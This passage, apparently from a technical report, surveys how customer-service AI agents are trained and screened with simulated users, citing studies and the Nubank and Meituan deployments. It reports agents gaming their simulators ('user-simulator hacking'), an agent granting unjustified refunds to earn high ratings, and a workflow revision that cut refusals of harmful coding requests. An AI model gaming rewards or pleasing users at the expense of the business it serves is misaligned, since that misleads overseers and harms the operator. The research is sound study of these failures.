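The differences among the role-players could be due to chance, even though the Qwen3 models are considerably more capable than the Qwen2.5 model. Among the fine-tuned simulators, the largest was clearly the best to train against. Suh and colleagues' explanation is that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person, while a larger model learns more from real messages. This matches their finding that the larger models predicted real users' words better.

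Several limits make it risky to apply these results to a customer-service agent. The assistants had only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, and a stronger assistant might gain less from either kind of training. They had no tools, database or business rules, and all the conversations were in English. The people in the study did only writing tasks, where a realistic simulator seems to help most. They never tried an assistant trained with personas, so the 50.6% applies to the simplest role-player. Each combination of simulator and assistant had a single training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

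A fine-tuned simulator also depends on the conversations it learned from. As the assistant changes, it may write things that no user in those conversations had to answer, and the simulator's replies can then become unrealistic in ways the assistant can exploit. Starting simulations partway through real conversations also helps with this problem, but Suh and colleagues point out that an assistant that practises for only a turn or two may never learn that asking a clarifying question leads to better results later.

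### Rising reward, falling score

An experiment in *LOGIGEN*, a method from Baidu and Tsinghua University for generating training tasks, is closer to the hotel's case because its agents use tools to change a database. The researchers call the problem "user-simulator hacking". They trained two copies of an agent built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. The only difference was the simulator's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. One copy trained with the temperature at 0.1, where the simulator replies in nearly the same way each time, and the other at 1.0, where its replies vary much more.

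The agent with the predictable simulator earned higher rewards and earned them sooner, which would look like success in an ordinary training run. The researchers then tested successive versions of both agents on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. On the shop tasks, the first agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent's score held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first agent's.

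When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the same benchmark, the decline didn't appear. The tasks were new to the agent in both cases, so a developer who tested new scenarios with the familiar simulator would have missed the problem. The reward came from comparing databases, so a judge's taste can't be the cause, which leaves the simulator's behaviour. *LOGIGEN* suggests that the agent learned to phrase its questions so that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave extra hints or favourable answers, though the evidence is the pattern of scores, not a count of such hints.

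The experiment is small, with two settings and no human participants, so "falling competence" means a falling score with GPT-4.1. Temperature is also a crude way to add variety. A simulated guest may phrase the same request in ten ways, but she is equally patient each time and never loses her booking number. The researchers regard their approach as a first step and propose using several models as simulators, adding interruptions and personas, and making tasks harder. Other teams now build variety into the simulator's training. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, rewards a simulator for showing an assigned behaviour at a suitable point in the conversation.

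The finding also affects how to read *LOGIGEN*'s main result, a 79.5% success rate on τ²-Bench. The customer in that test was again DeepSeek-V3.2, the simulator used in training, at the more varied setting. The untrained model scored 40.7% with the same customer, and much of that 39-point gain is probably real. But several rival agents were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer, so the ranking mixes agents that had a familiar customer with agents that may not have.

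### Refunds in return for good ratings

In the examples so far, the agent gained points that a real user would not have given it. An agent can also learn to please users at the business's expense, and in that case real users may be as misleading as simulated ones.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change themselves as they gain experience. One was a customer-service agent that stored its past conversations and their ratings, and looked up similar cases before answering. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of service and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund during the previous ten rounds and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

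The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a made-up history of actions and feedback. When shown the history, seven leading models chose an action that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases. They never did so without the history. Telling the models to treat past cases as reference material and decide for themselves reduced the figure to 51.4%. The histories were written to encourage the harmful choice, so these rates give little indication of how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

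The hotel's refund case suggests that the criterion is at fault. If the loop rewards satisfaction, H itself goes up when the agent gives Marta a refund she isn't due, so replacing the simulated guests with people wouldn't fix the problem. The loop would still need the database check or the refund tool that enforces the rule.

### Does revising a prompt overfit in the same way?

All the training experiments above used reinforcement learning, but many developers change only the prompt. This may cause less overfitting, because a prompt holds far less detail than billions of weights, and a loop that edits prompts usually runs far fewer conversations than the 100,000 in one of Suh and colleagues' training runs. A person can also read the prompt and question an instruction such as "ask the guest to confirm that everything is settled", but can't read a habit from a network's weights.

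An LLM that edits the agent's prompt may turn the habits of simulated users into instructions, because it works from their transcripts. If every simulated guest has the booking number ready, it might write "always ask for the booking number first, and do not search by name". This looks sensible and saves a turn, but it leaves a real guest who has lost the confirmation email with no way forward. The simulated conversations won't reveal the problem, because every guest in them has the number.

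The nearest evidence comes from Shao and colleagues. Their refund-granting agent changed through its stored memories, while its weights stayed the same. In another experiment, a program revised a programming agent's workflow over 20 rounds to improve its score on coding problems. The final workflow wrote three solutions and selected among them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because this seemingly harmless selection step favored more detailed solutions, and the most detailed solution to a harmful request is often the most dangerous.

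So a loop can damage behaviour that its score doesn't cover, even when no weights are trained. However, neither experiment measured overfitting to a simulated user, and the published tests of GEPA, the prompt optimiser, didn't include one. Researchers could measure this directly by revising a prompt against one simulator for many rounds and testing each version with a different simulator and with people. Until someone does this, the claim that prompts overfit less is a reasonable guess.

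### A second simulator as a warning sign

A cross-simulator test is cheap enough to run throughout development. The developer needs the results of an old and a new version with both simulators, because a low score with the second simulator may only mean that its users are harder to serve. If A is the score with the simulator used in development and B the score with another, the part of the gain that fails to carry over is

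(A_new − A_old) − (B_new − B_old)

This figure is 20 − 12 = 8 points for Suh and colleagues' assistant trained with the plain role-player, when the fine-tuned simulator does the second test. It is 1.2 + 3.3 = 4.5 points for Kreyssig and colleagues' agents between 1,000 and 4,000 dialogues with the learned simulator. The figure is a rough signal because scores near the top of the scale have less room to rise. A falling B is a stronger signal than a slowly rising B, since it means further optimisation is making the agent worse with at least one kind of user.

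The choice of the second simulator matters. The assistant from Suh and colleagues' study gained 19.6 and 16.7 points with the other two role-players, almost as much as the 20 it gained with its own simulator. A developer testing with either one would have seen little reason for concern. Two LLMs that follow similar prompts share many habits, such as politeness and a readiness to supply details, so an agent that fits one will often fit the other. A better second simulator is one of a different kind, such as one trained on real customers' messages.

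Even with the fine-tuned simulators, the assistant still showed a 12-point gain, while people showed no preference for it. One possible reason is that the same two judges scored every row of the table and had also awarded the rewards in training. If the assistant had learned to write replies that those judges score highly, changing the simulated user would not reveal it. The study can't settle this, because people compared replies on writing tasks while the judges scored whole conversations on many subjects. A simple remedy is to change the judges along with the simulator, as Suh and colleagues did on WildBench.

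Testing an agent with a second simulator can miss overfitting to the first. It can also exaggerate overfitting. In one case, agents that succeeded 45.5% of the time with a learned simulator satisfied about nine in ten people. In the formula for the gain, H is the success rate with people, and a second simulator only provides another value of S. The developer can use that value to decide when to suspect overfitting and which transcripts to read, but measuring the real gain requires people to use both versions.

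The second simulator, like a frozen test, becomes less informative each time the developer uses its results to choose a version or decide when to stop training. It is therefore best to keep that simulator's transcripts away from whatever edits the prompt, and to leave another simulator unused until the agent is finished.

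## Does it help if the simulated user changes with the agent?

Testing an agent with a second simulator can show that it has begun to overfit to the first, but doesn't prevent the overfitting. Some researchers therefore change the simulated user while they develop the agent.

One reason to change the simulated user along with the agent is that an agent can overfit to a fixed simulator, as Suh and colleagues' assistant seems to have done. When the simulator changes, a trick that worked before may stop working.

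Another reason to update the simulator along with the agent is that a fixed simulator can become less realistic as the agent changes. Google Research's *ConvApparel*, a project on the realism of simulated users, notes that developers often use a simulator to test agents quite unlike the one that produced the simulator's training data. The agent can also stop learning from a fixed simulator. Once the hotel's agent handles every patient guest well, it learns nothing from more of them.

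The main objection is that two programs that learn together can develop conventions that people don't use. Scores from different rounds also can't be compared. Suppose the hotel's developer trains three versions of the agent, each with a new version of the simulator. The pass rates here are invented.

| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Agent 2 | 84% | 79% | 66% |
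| Agent 3 | 71% | 83% | 78% |

Agent 3 is far better than agent 1 with the two newer simulators and worse with the oldest. It may have learned to deal with impatient guests by rushing everyone. A developer who tests each agent only with the simulator from its own round sees just 80%, 79% and 78%, which looks like a slow decline.

### Two bots that learn to talk from nothing

Arkhangorodsky, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play*, studied joint learning in a game small enough to analyse completely. A user bot receives a destination at random, either Starbucks or Peet's, two chains of coffee shops. It says one of the two names. The agent bot hears the name but can't see the destination, and drives to one of the shops. Both bots then receive the same reward:

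- −1 if the agent drives to the wrong shop
- +1.1 if it drives to the right shop and the user named that shop
- +1 if it drives to the right shop although the user named the other one

Both bots start with no information about what the names mean. At first they speak and drive at random, and both improve through reinforcement learning. The researchers ran this process 100 times with each of two learning algorithms, and each run had 27,000 dialogues.

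With one algorithm, 97 runs ended with a truthful user and an obedient agent, and 3 ended in what the researchers call "opposite day". With the other algorithm, the split was 84 to 16. On opposite day, the user says "Peet's" when it wants Starbucks, and the agent drives to Starbucks. Every simulated trip ends at the right shop, but a real passenger who asked for Starbucks would be taken to Peet's.

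The bots get stuck because neither can improve alone. If the user bot started telling the truth while the agent still reversed everything, each trip would end at the wrong shop and both would lose a point. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium, and this game has seven. In another, the user always says "Starbucks" and the agent always drives there, so half the trips go wrong.

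Only the extra 0.1 for naming the right shop gives bots trained from scratch an incentive to use words as people do. Without it, telling the truth and always saying the opposite would earn the same reward. Even with the bonus, the learning algorithms sometimes failed to find the better solution. Arkhangorodsky and colleagues also computed all seven equilibria and picked the one with the highest reward, which took less than a second. This works because the game has only eight possible outcomes. The researchers did not test the bots with people.

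LLMs start from human text, so both models already use "Starbucks" to mean Starbucks, and a complete reversal is unlikely. Milder conventions are easier to imagine, such as a simulated guest learning to answer the agent's numbered list with another numbered list. That would help both models, but few real guests reply that way. Training the simulator on real conversations can limit this drift. *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (2025) describes a simulator trained against a discriminator, a model that tries to tell simulated users from real ones. The discriminator's accuracy dropped sharply after three rounds. But the simulator changes in response to the discriminator, so it becomes more lifelike without necessarily keeping up with a new agent.

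### SCOPE and its population of simulators

*One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem with a single simulator to mode collapse, an LLM's tendency to give much the same answer every time even when many are plausible. An LLM that plays Marta in a hundred conversations might say "yesterday" in ninety of them. The agent then learns a narrow strategy that suits this answer but works poorly with other simulators and with people.

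Their simpler remedy, Verbalized Sampling, doesn't require training the simulator. The LLM writes several possible replies with a probability for each, and the program draws one. Asked when she booked, Marta might say "yesterday" (50%), "not sure, my husband did it" (30%) or "does that matter?" (20%).

The more ambitious remedy is co-training, for which they released a framework called SCOPE:

1. The developer starts with a population of simulators, all of them models that can be trained.
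2. The agent holds conversations with members of this population.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the agent and the simulators together.
4. Saved versions of the simulators from earlier in training return as partners.

The last step comes from the description of SCOPE in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems. This step addresses the problem in the table above, because agent 3 would have kept interacting with simulator 1 and could not have forgotten how to serve that simulator's guests. It should also make private conventions harder to maintain, since all the old and new partners would have to share them.

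Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on τ²-Bench, on a task of persuading someone to give to charity, and on CooperBench, which tests cooperation. Compared with training on a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling raised success in held-out tests by up to 9%, and co-training by up to 14%. The gain was similar when people tried the agents, and this human test makes SCOPE the best-supported case for a changing simulator.

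It is less clear how much of the gain comes from changing the simulator and how much from variety. Verbalized Sampling doesn't change the simulator's weights and still achieved a good part of the improvement, although the two "up to" figures may come from different benchmarks. *MIMESIS* also shows that a good fixed simulator can train agents well. Its simulator learned from human conversations and can show 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with a frozen copy of it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This held for all nine user models not used in training, though those were also simulators. Comparing a varied but frozen population of simulators with one that keeps learning, with a final test on people, would settle the question.

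### EAU, where a supervising model makes the changes

In SCOPE, the simulators change through training. In *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a supervising model makes the changes instead, usually Claude Opus 5 working as a coding agent. EAU stands for environment, agent and user, because the supervisor can alter the conditions around all three.

The simulated user combines a set of response rules with an LLM. The rules are code that determines which fact the user reveals in reply to which question. The rules play the user with probability ε, and the LLM does with probability 1 − ε. The rules are predictable and easy to edit, while the LLM sounds more natural and varies more.

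While the agent trains by reinforcement learning, the supervisor reads the transcripts, rewards and training statistics at fixed intervals. It looks for the cause of any problem and changes a setting, a reward or the code. The program checks that the new value is within a permitted range, and allows a harder setting only if the agent has recently succeeded at least 80% of the time. Most changes take effect without stopping the run, but if the damage is too great, the supervisor restarts training. It also keeps notes on what helped, for use in later runs.

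One of the tests was ColBench, in which the agent writes a program from an incomplete description and has to ask a simulated colleague for the missing details. There is a record of what the supervisor did during two full training runs on ColBench.

| Change or fault | Effect during training | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user may reveal three facts per reply instead of one | It gave away the reference solution | Reversed |
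| Simulated user volunteers information more often | Success rose, but the agent's rate of asking questions fell from 40% to 26% | Reversed |
| Counter of the agent's questions skipped messages that also answered one | 41% of conversations got stuck | Code repaired |
| Limit of six turns instead of ten | Pass rate fell by 24.6 points | Reversed |

The second row is an example of a simulator-specific gain. A supervisor that looked only at the success rate would have kept the change, and the agent would have learned to wait for information instead of asking for it.

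For the final evaluation, Cai and colleagues used separate tasks and a fixed simulator, GPT-4o-mini, and did not give the supervisor the results. On ColBench, a small agent built on Qwen3-4B and trained with EAU succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier training method and 20.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent reached 20.7% when the supervising model had only a general instruction to improve the training, without the response rules or EAU's procedures for intervening during a run. On τ²-Bench, which is closer to the hotel's task, EAU averaged only 21.5%, compared with 18.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On the shop tasks, it scored 18.1%, below the earlier method's 24.4%.

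These results support having a supervisor monitor and repair the training, but they provide much less evidence about whether it helps for the user to adapt to the agent. The supervisor could have changed ε, but it stayed at 0.5 in both recorded ColBench runs. Without a supervisor, the agent succeeded 21.3% of the time with the mixture of simulated users and 20.0% with the LLM alone, a difference well within the variation between evaluations. Many of the useful recorded interventions were repairs or reversals that a better fixed simulator might not have needed. EAU also used up to five training runs plus the supervisor's computing, so the comparison with other methods isn't one of equal compute. No people took part in any of the tests.

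### Simulated users that look for weaknesses

A simulator can also change to make the agent fail, but this is easy to do badly. If the simulated Marta never gives her booking number, every agent fails and the developer learns nothing. A difficult user must still want what the scenario says she wants and provide what the agent needs to achieve it.

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) designed four difficult customers by hand. One asks for services the agent can't provide, one wanders off the subject and complains if the agent ignores the digression, one loses patience, and one sends fragments. To keep the tasks solvable, an LLM tracks which information the customer has given the agent. If the simulator cuts a message off halfway, the LLM marks the lost part as unsent and the customer supplies it later.

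When simulated customers both went off topic and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini's success on a set of travel bookings fell from 92.7% to 76.1%. With impatient customers, agents apologised so much that some ran out of permitted steps before finishing the task. Training on difficult customers raised a small Qwen model's average success over cooperative customers and all four difficult types from 78.8% to 86.9%. The same simulator supplied the training and test customers, so this doesn't show a gain with people. Nine annotators judged how realistic the customers were by comparing conversations, without using the agents themselves. They preferred Shim and colleagues' simulator to one that had only a prompt describing the behaviour about 70% of the time.

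*ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) automates the design of simulated users. An LLM reads a description of the system and writes ordinary personas and difficult ones meant to push the system to its limits. Another LLM call checks each of the system's replies for a breakdown, a point where the conversation becomes hard to continue. For an assistant that helps people set goals, breakdowns rose from 4.2 per ten conversations with ordinary personas to 30.8 with difficult ones. This was partly because the conversations were longer, but the rate per reply also rose, from 0.03 to 0.13. For a travel-booking system that already had trouble with ordinary personas, breakdowns per ten conversations rose only from 22.6 to 25.2, less than the variation between runs.

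The counts are approximate, because the detector disagreed with human labels on about a third of the replies in an English test set. Mayr and colleagues reviewed conversations by hand and confirmed that the difficult personas had caused relevant breakdowns, but they don't report how many were genuine. They also didn't separately check that each persona's goal stayed achievable, or replace the simulated difficult users with people. The personas come from the system's description and don't adapt when the system does well.

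### Searching for a hard but fair customer

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, present StressSim, a simulated customer that adapts to the agent. One LLM call tracks the customer's goals, another plans the customer's next move, and a third writes the message. A search changes only the planner's instructions, separately for each task, using 20 trial conversations per task. It tries some instructions on the agent. An LLM then reads the transcripts and rewrites the more successful instructions to make the customer harder to serve. The method closely resembles the prompt optimiser GEPA, with the aim reversed.

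The score for a conversation is

R = −(share of sub-tasks completed) − 5 × (1 − C)

where C is 1 if the customer's behaviour was valid and 0 otherwise. A valid customer has to convey all the necessary information and must also be natural, consistent, cooperative enough to make progress, not too repetitive, and sincere about the goal. Making the agent fail completely gains at most one point, so one invalid conversation in five is enough to cancel the largest possible gain.

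In the resulting instructions, the simulated user often holds back a detail until the conversation reaches a certain stage, or changes or withholds consent just as the agent is about to act. Marta could fairly agree to cancel and then ask, before the agent does it, whether she will get her money, but it would be unfair for her to decide that she no longer cares about the room.

On τ-bench's shop tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash's chance of passing on a single attempt fell from 58.8% with an ordinary simulated customer to 38.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 48.0% to 33.2%. The chance of passing the same task four times in a row fell more, from 32.0% to 10.0% for Gemini and from 29.6% to 11.2% for Sol. Gemini's chance of passing at least once in four attempts fell only from 78.8% to 66.8%, which suggests that most of the tasks were still solvable but the agent had become less reliable at them.

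The search didn't always find the hardest customer. On the travel bookings, the search lowered Gemini's four-in-a-row rate from 91.6% to 62.0%, while one of Shim and colleagues' hand-designed customers, who asks for unavailable services, lowered it to 16.0%. In that case, 98% of the hand-designed customer's conversations were valid at the first attempt. So it makes sense for a developer to test a list of known difficulties as well as run a search.

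LLM judges decided whether each conversation was valid, and Sharma and colleagues discarded and repeated the invalid ones. Two people labelled 100 conversations using the same criteria. Their agreement with the judge (κ) was 0.68 and 0.84 on overall validity, but only 0.34 and 0.74 on whether the customer had conveyed all the information, mainly because the judge rejected conversations that the people accepted. Such mistakes discard usable conversations but don't count unfair failures against the agent. Nobody compared the tactics with the behaviour of real customers or had people try them on the agents. The agents' scores are for the worst fair customer the search could find, and would probably be lower with a longer search.

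### Finding faults and comparing versions

StressSim's results also show why a search for faults is a poor way to rank agents. The table shows how often agents passed a shop task four times in a row, with simulated customers optimised against different agents.

| Customers | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Optimised against GPT-5.4 nano | 18.4% | 26.4% |
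| Optimised against Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0% | 30.4% |
| Optimised against GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 11.2% |

If a developer collects the customers that make Gemini fail and then switches to Sol, the score with those customers triples, from 10.0% to 30.4%. Sol is no better than Gemini with ordinary customers, so the apparent improvement comes from having picked customers that made Gemini fail. The same can happen between two versions of the hotel's agent if the developer tests the new version only on guests that made the old one fail.

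The table also supports repeating the search for each new agent. Customers that Gemini handled badly had no effect on Sol, but a new search found others that did. A fixed list of difficult customers will gradually stop revealing faults, even if the agent still has many.

It makes sense to use a changing simulator to find faults and a frozen test to compare versions. The frozen test has to keep the same scenarios, checks, user-simulating model and prompt for that model. In EAU's evaluation, for example, a supervisor could change almost anything during training but nothing in the final test. Liu and colleagues similarly say that systems whose judges evolve need independent points of reference.

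At the hotel, the developer would run the search against each new version of the agent, and a person would read the failures to check whether the guest was fair and the agent was at fault. Failures that meet both conditions can go into the scenarios used for revisions. If the developer also wants to add some to the frozen test, the older versions have to retake the extended test, and the new scenarios should come from equally long searches against every version being compared. Otherwise the version that supplied most of the failures will look worse than it is.

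## Have agents developed this way done better with real customers?

At two companies that have published live results, agents developed with simulated users did at least as well with customers as the agents they were meant to replace. Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, raised both customer satisfaction and the share of requests its agent handled without human staff. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a cheaper model that matched the satisfaction ratings of the leading commercial model it was meant to replace. Neither company also developed the same agent without simulation, so the results don't directly show how much simulation helped, but they do show which decisions the simulator influenced and which needed real customers.

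### Nubank's screening loop

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how Nubank uses simulation to decide which versions of an agent to test with customers. The developers write down what they expect a change to achieve and what result would justify trying it on customers. They run the current and changed agents with the same simulator settings, and LLM judges score both sets of conversations. If the changed agent meets the criterion, it becomes eligible for an A/B test with customers; otherwise, the developers revise it.

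The simulator is a commercial product called Snowglobe. It uses a description of the agent and its tools to generate requests customers might have and fictional customers to make them. The component that plays a customer also answers the agent's tool calls with made-up records, so no real card is affected. Because there is no underlying database for code to check, Nubank relies on judges.

Nubank used the loop on two agents. Card Delivery helps customers who ask where their card is and can reissue a lost one. Its successor, Card Management, handles a wider range of card requests.

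### Four versions, scored twice

To check the simulator, Alcobaça and colleagues took four versions of Card Delivery that had already served customers. For each version, they compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones. The same judges scored both sets on five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had collected a complete delivery address. As a baseline, the researchers built a plain simulator in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer and, in separate calls, made up the tool results. The table gives the average failure rate over the five questions.

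| Who played the customer | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 40.8% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 29.7% |
| Snowglobe | 33.1% | 55.6% | 33.8% | 30.3% |
| Plain simulator | 45.3% | 43.2% | 37.9% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe's scores correlate at 0.74 with those from real conversations, and version 4 is best and version 2 worst on both. The plain simulator's scores correlate at −0.09. Version 4 came last on them, so a team that trusted them could have held back its best agent. The plain simulator used a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only one prompt, and a better prompt might have done well.

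With only four versions, a correlation of 0.74 or higher would turn up 13% of the time even if the two sets of scores were unrelated. This assumes the scores are normally distributed, in which case a correlation calculated from four pairs is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The ranking is no stronger as evidence, since a random order would have at most one pair the wrong way round 17% of the time (4 of the 24 possible orders).

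The table also shows that Snowglobe judged the size of differences poorly. Version 2's failure rate was 22.5 points higher than version 1's in simulation but only 2.9 points higher with customers. Version 3 was 4.5 points better than version 1 with customers, but simulation showed no improvement. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, found a similar problem in marketing. A general-purpose model systematically exaggerated the effects when they used it to simulate 67 past A/B tests. Calibrating the simulation with data from before each test reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77.

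Snowglobe's simulated customers also wrote more than real ones, with a median of 111 words over six messages compared with 19 words over three. About a quarter of real conversations contained a single customer message, and an agent screened with these simulations gets little practice with customers that brief. Seven of Nubank's experts read 100 unlabelled conversations and recognised 35 of the 50 simulated ones.

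### From judges' scores to satisfied customers

The 0.74 compares judges' scores with other scores from the same judges, so it doesn't measure customers' own opinions. An earlier Nubank paper, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), partly fills this gap. It explains how the company built the judges and compares their scores with customer surveys.

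Three analysts labelled each example conversation and explained their decisions. GEPA, the prompt optimiser, then used those explanations to rewrite the judges' prompts. On the four questions with published results, the improved judges agreed with the majority of analysts 73% to 89% of the time. For the question about delivery addresses, the judge was right 69% of the time with a handwritten prompt and 89% with the rewritten one. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 78% of the time.

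After a chat, Nubank asks customers how likely they are to recommend it, and measures satisfaction as the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. Across 11 versions of Card Delivery, those with lower failure rates before release tended to get higher satisfaction scores afterwards. The two best versions cut failures by roughly 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by up to 37 points, while one that barely reduced failures had little effect on satisfaction.

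This is more relevant evidence than the 0.74, but Gupta and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. They scored agents before release using real conversations, simulated ones or both, and don't separate the two. They also measured every change from a first version that could only search help articles or transfer the customer, so some of the pattern may only reflect that agents do better when they can look up a delivery.

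### What changed for Nubank's customers

For Card Management, the developers used a judge to decide whether the agent had transferred a customer to human staff unnecessarily. The first version made unnecessary transfers in 22.4% of simulated conversations. The rate was 34.0% after each of two manual revisions of the prompt, and 28.8% with a different architecture. The developers then revised the prompt using simulated examples, and the rate fell to 16.0% in the fifth version. Card Management then went to a live test against Card Delivery.

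In a second project, the team looked for a replacement for GPT-5.2, the model behind Card Management. They tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download. The table shows the live results with 95% intervals. Self-service, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human, is in percentage points, and satisfaction is in points.

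| Live comparison | Change in self-service | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Card Management against Card Delivery | +4.90 (4.08 to 5.71) | +36.69 (32.81 to 40.57) |
| Qwen3.5 against GPT-5.2 in Card Management | +8.82 (7.95 to 9.69) | −1.21 (−3.97 to 1.55) |

An agent can often raise one of these figures by lowering the other, for example by passing every difficult customer to human staff. Both rose in the first test, so this can't explain the result. The gain in satisfaction is very large, but it comes from comparing two agents that handle different ranges of tasks. Nubank didn't report a live test of Card Management's fifth version against its first. In simulation, needless transfers fell by 6.4 points, which is about the size of the live gain in self-service. It is hard to see how that fall could account for most of a 37-point rise in satisfaction.

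The second comparison is easier to interpret because the agent's job stayed the same. In simulation, Qwen3.5 left fewer conversations incomplete than GPT-5.2 (22.6% against 37.6%), but it failed the check on retrieving status information more often (35.2% against 2.4%). The developers reworked the prompt to reduce that fault before any customer encountered it. Simulation was clearly useful here, since testing 29 configurations on customers would have been impractical. But Nubank couldn't have learned from simulated scores alone how customers would weigh more completed conversations against more failed lookups.

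Alcobaça and colleagues report no live results for the versions that the screen rejected, so they can't say how often the screen discards an agent that customers would have liked, or how much worse the live results would have been without screening. Nubank could find out by releasing a small random sample of rejected versions, leaving out any with dangerous faults.

Development also became faster. Ten versions of Card Delivery took 212 days, or about 21 days each, while five versions of Card Management took 22 days, or 4.4 days each. Alcobaça and colleagues report this as 4.8 times faster, and Rajpal and Gupta (2026) promise "20× faster" in the title of their conference talk, *Simulation-Maxxing*. Even the smaller figure probably overstates what simulation contributed, because Card Management started from Card Delivery's prompts and tools, its developers had more experience, and most versions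 of Card Delivery had gone through live tests. But a simulated batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes, so simulation may still have saved considerable time.

Two founders of the company that sells Snowglobe co-wrote the study that found it better than a plain simulator. According to AI Engineer's *Snowglobe*, a profile of the product, the company is Guardrails AI, and its founders include Shreya Rajpal, the chief executive, and Zayd Simjee. Their involvement doesn't make the live results wrong, but someone with no stake in the product should repeat the comparison.

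Gupta and colleagues report higher satisfaction for all five agents that Nubank developed with these methods, by 4.5 points for questions about credit limits and 40 points for overdue debts. All five still scored below expert human staff, by 1.1 points for the Card Management agent and 23.6 points for the debt agent.

### Meituan's simulated business

Meituan's agent handles complaints about food deliveries in Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong and four Gulf states. The agent originally ran on GPT-5.4. *CARE* describes a replacement based on Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters. The first version learned by imitating past conversations from Meituan's service. Five more versions followed, each trained on mistakes the previous one had made with customers.

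The testing stage uses simulation. A program reads the latest operating procedures, finds each point where a fact or an action changes the right decision, and writes a scenario for it. It then freezes the set, which has 559 scenarios in the published comparison.

Suppose a customer reports that an order hasn't arrived. In one scenario the order is still on its way, and in another the system lists it as delivered. The customer's first message is the same in both, so the agent has to look up the order. In the second scenario, the simulated customer insists that nothing came, but only after the agent says the order was delivered. An agent that doesn't check won't trigger this reply, and the record of the conversation will show that it guessed.

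Code keeps the state of this small business world and updates it by

x_{t+1} = T(x_t, a_user, a_agent, Δt)

where x_t is the state before the turn, the two a's are what the user and the agent did, and Δt is the time that has passed on a virtual clock. A refund exists only if the agent carried out a valid refund action. Telling the customer "I have refunded you" changes nothing. The clock allows a refund review to finish hours later within the same test. Snowglobe uses one component for the customer and the tool results, but Meituan keeps them apart, so the simulated customer can't reveal what the agent has yet to look up.

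A conversation passes if

all required steps taken ∧ no forbidden action ∧ goal reached in the final state

Unlike τ-bench's check, this catches skipped confirmations. Afterwards, an external LLM reads the same simulated conversations for bad cases, such as a wrong claim, a broken rule or a reply in the wrong language. The two results count equally in a combined score:

S = ½ × [pass rate + (100 − bad-case rate)]

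A new version must score at least as high as the current one. It then serves some customers while GPT-5.4 serves others, and a person must approve its release.

### Mistakes with customers as training material

The training examples come from real traffic. An external LLM continuously inspects the agent's conversations without being told which version produced them, and an independent reviewer must confirm each failure. The next step is to look for the cause. If the rules, a tool or the judge was at fault, people fix that part and don't train the model on the case.

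One conversation from Saudi Arabia shows why this is needed. A customer had paid for desserts, but the shop had never confirmed the order. The agent looked up an older order from a different shop. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the correction but displayed the old order again for confirmation. The customer clicked "confirm", and the conversation ended with a transfer to a human before anyone had checked the right order. Reviewers confirmed the failure, but the lookup tool had also kept returning the old order, so training the model might have taught it to work around a broken tool.

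When the model is at fault, the external LLM cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and writes the smallest adequate correction. The correction may use only information available to the agent at that moment, and a separate verifier must accept it.

The agent then writes a new reply from the same point. A frozen copy of the model reads that reply too, but its prompt also includes the diagnosis and the correction. At each token, the training loss is

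max(Σ q(v) × [log q(v) − log p(v)], 0)

where p(v) is the probability that the agent gives to token v, q(v) is the probability that the informed copy gives it, and the sum runs over the copy's 32 likeliest tokens. Reducing the loss moves the agent towards what it would have written had it known about its mistake. The last round used only 280 corrected decisions.

### Better conversations, nearly the same pass rate

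The last column of the table compares customer satisfaction (the share of ratings with four or five stars) with GPT-5.4's in the same period.

| Version | Simulated pass rate | Bad-case rate in simulation | Combined score | Live satisfaction minus GPT-5.4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
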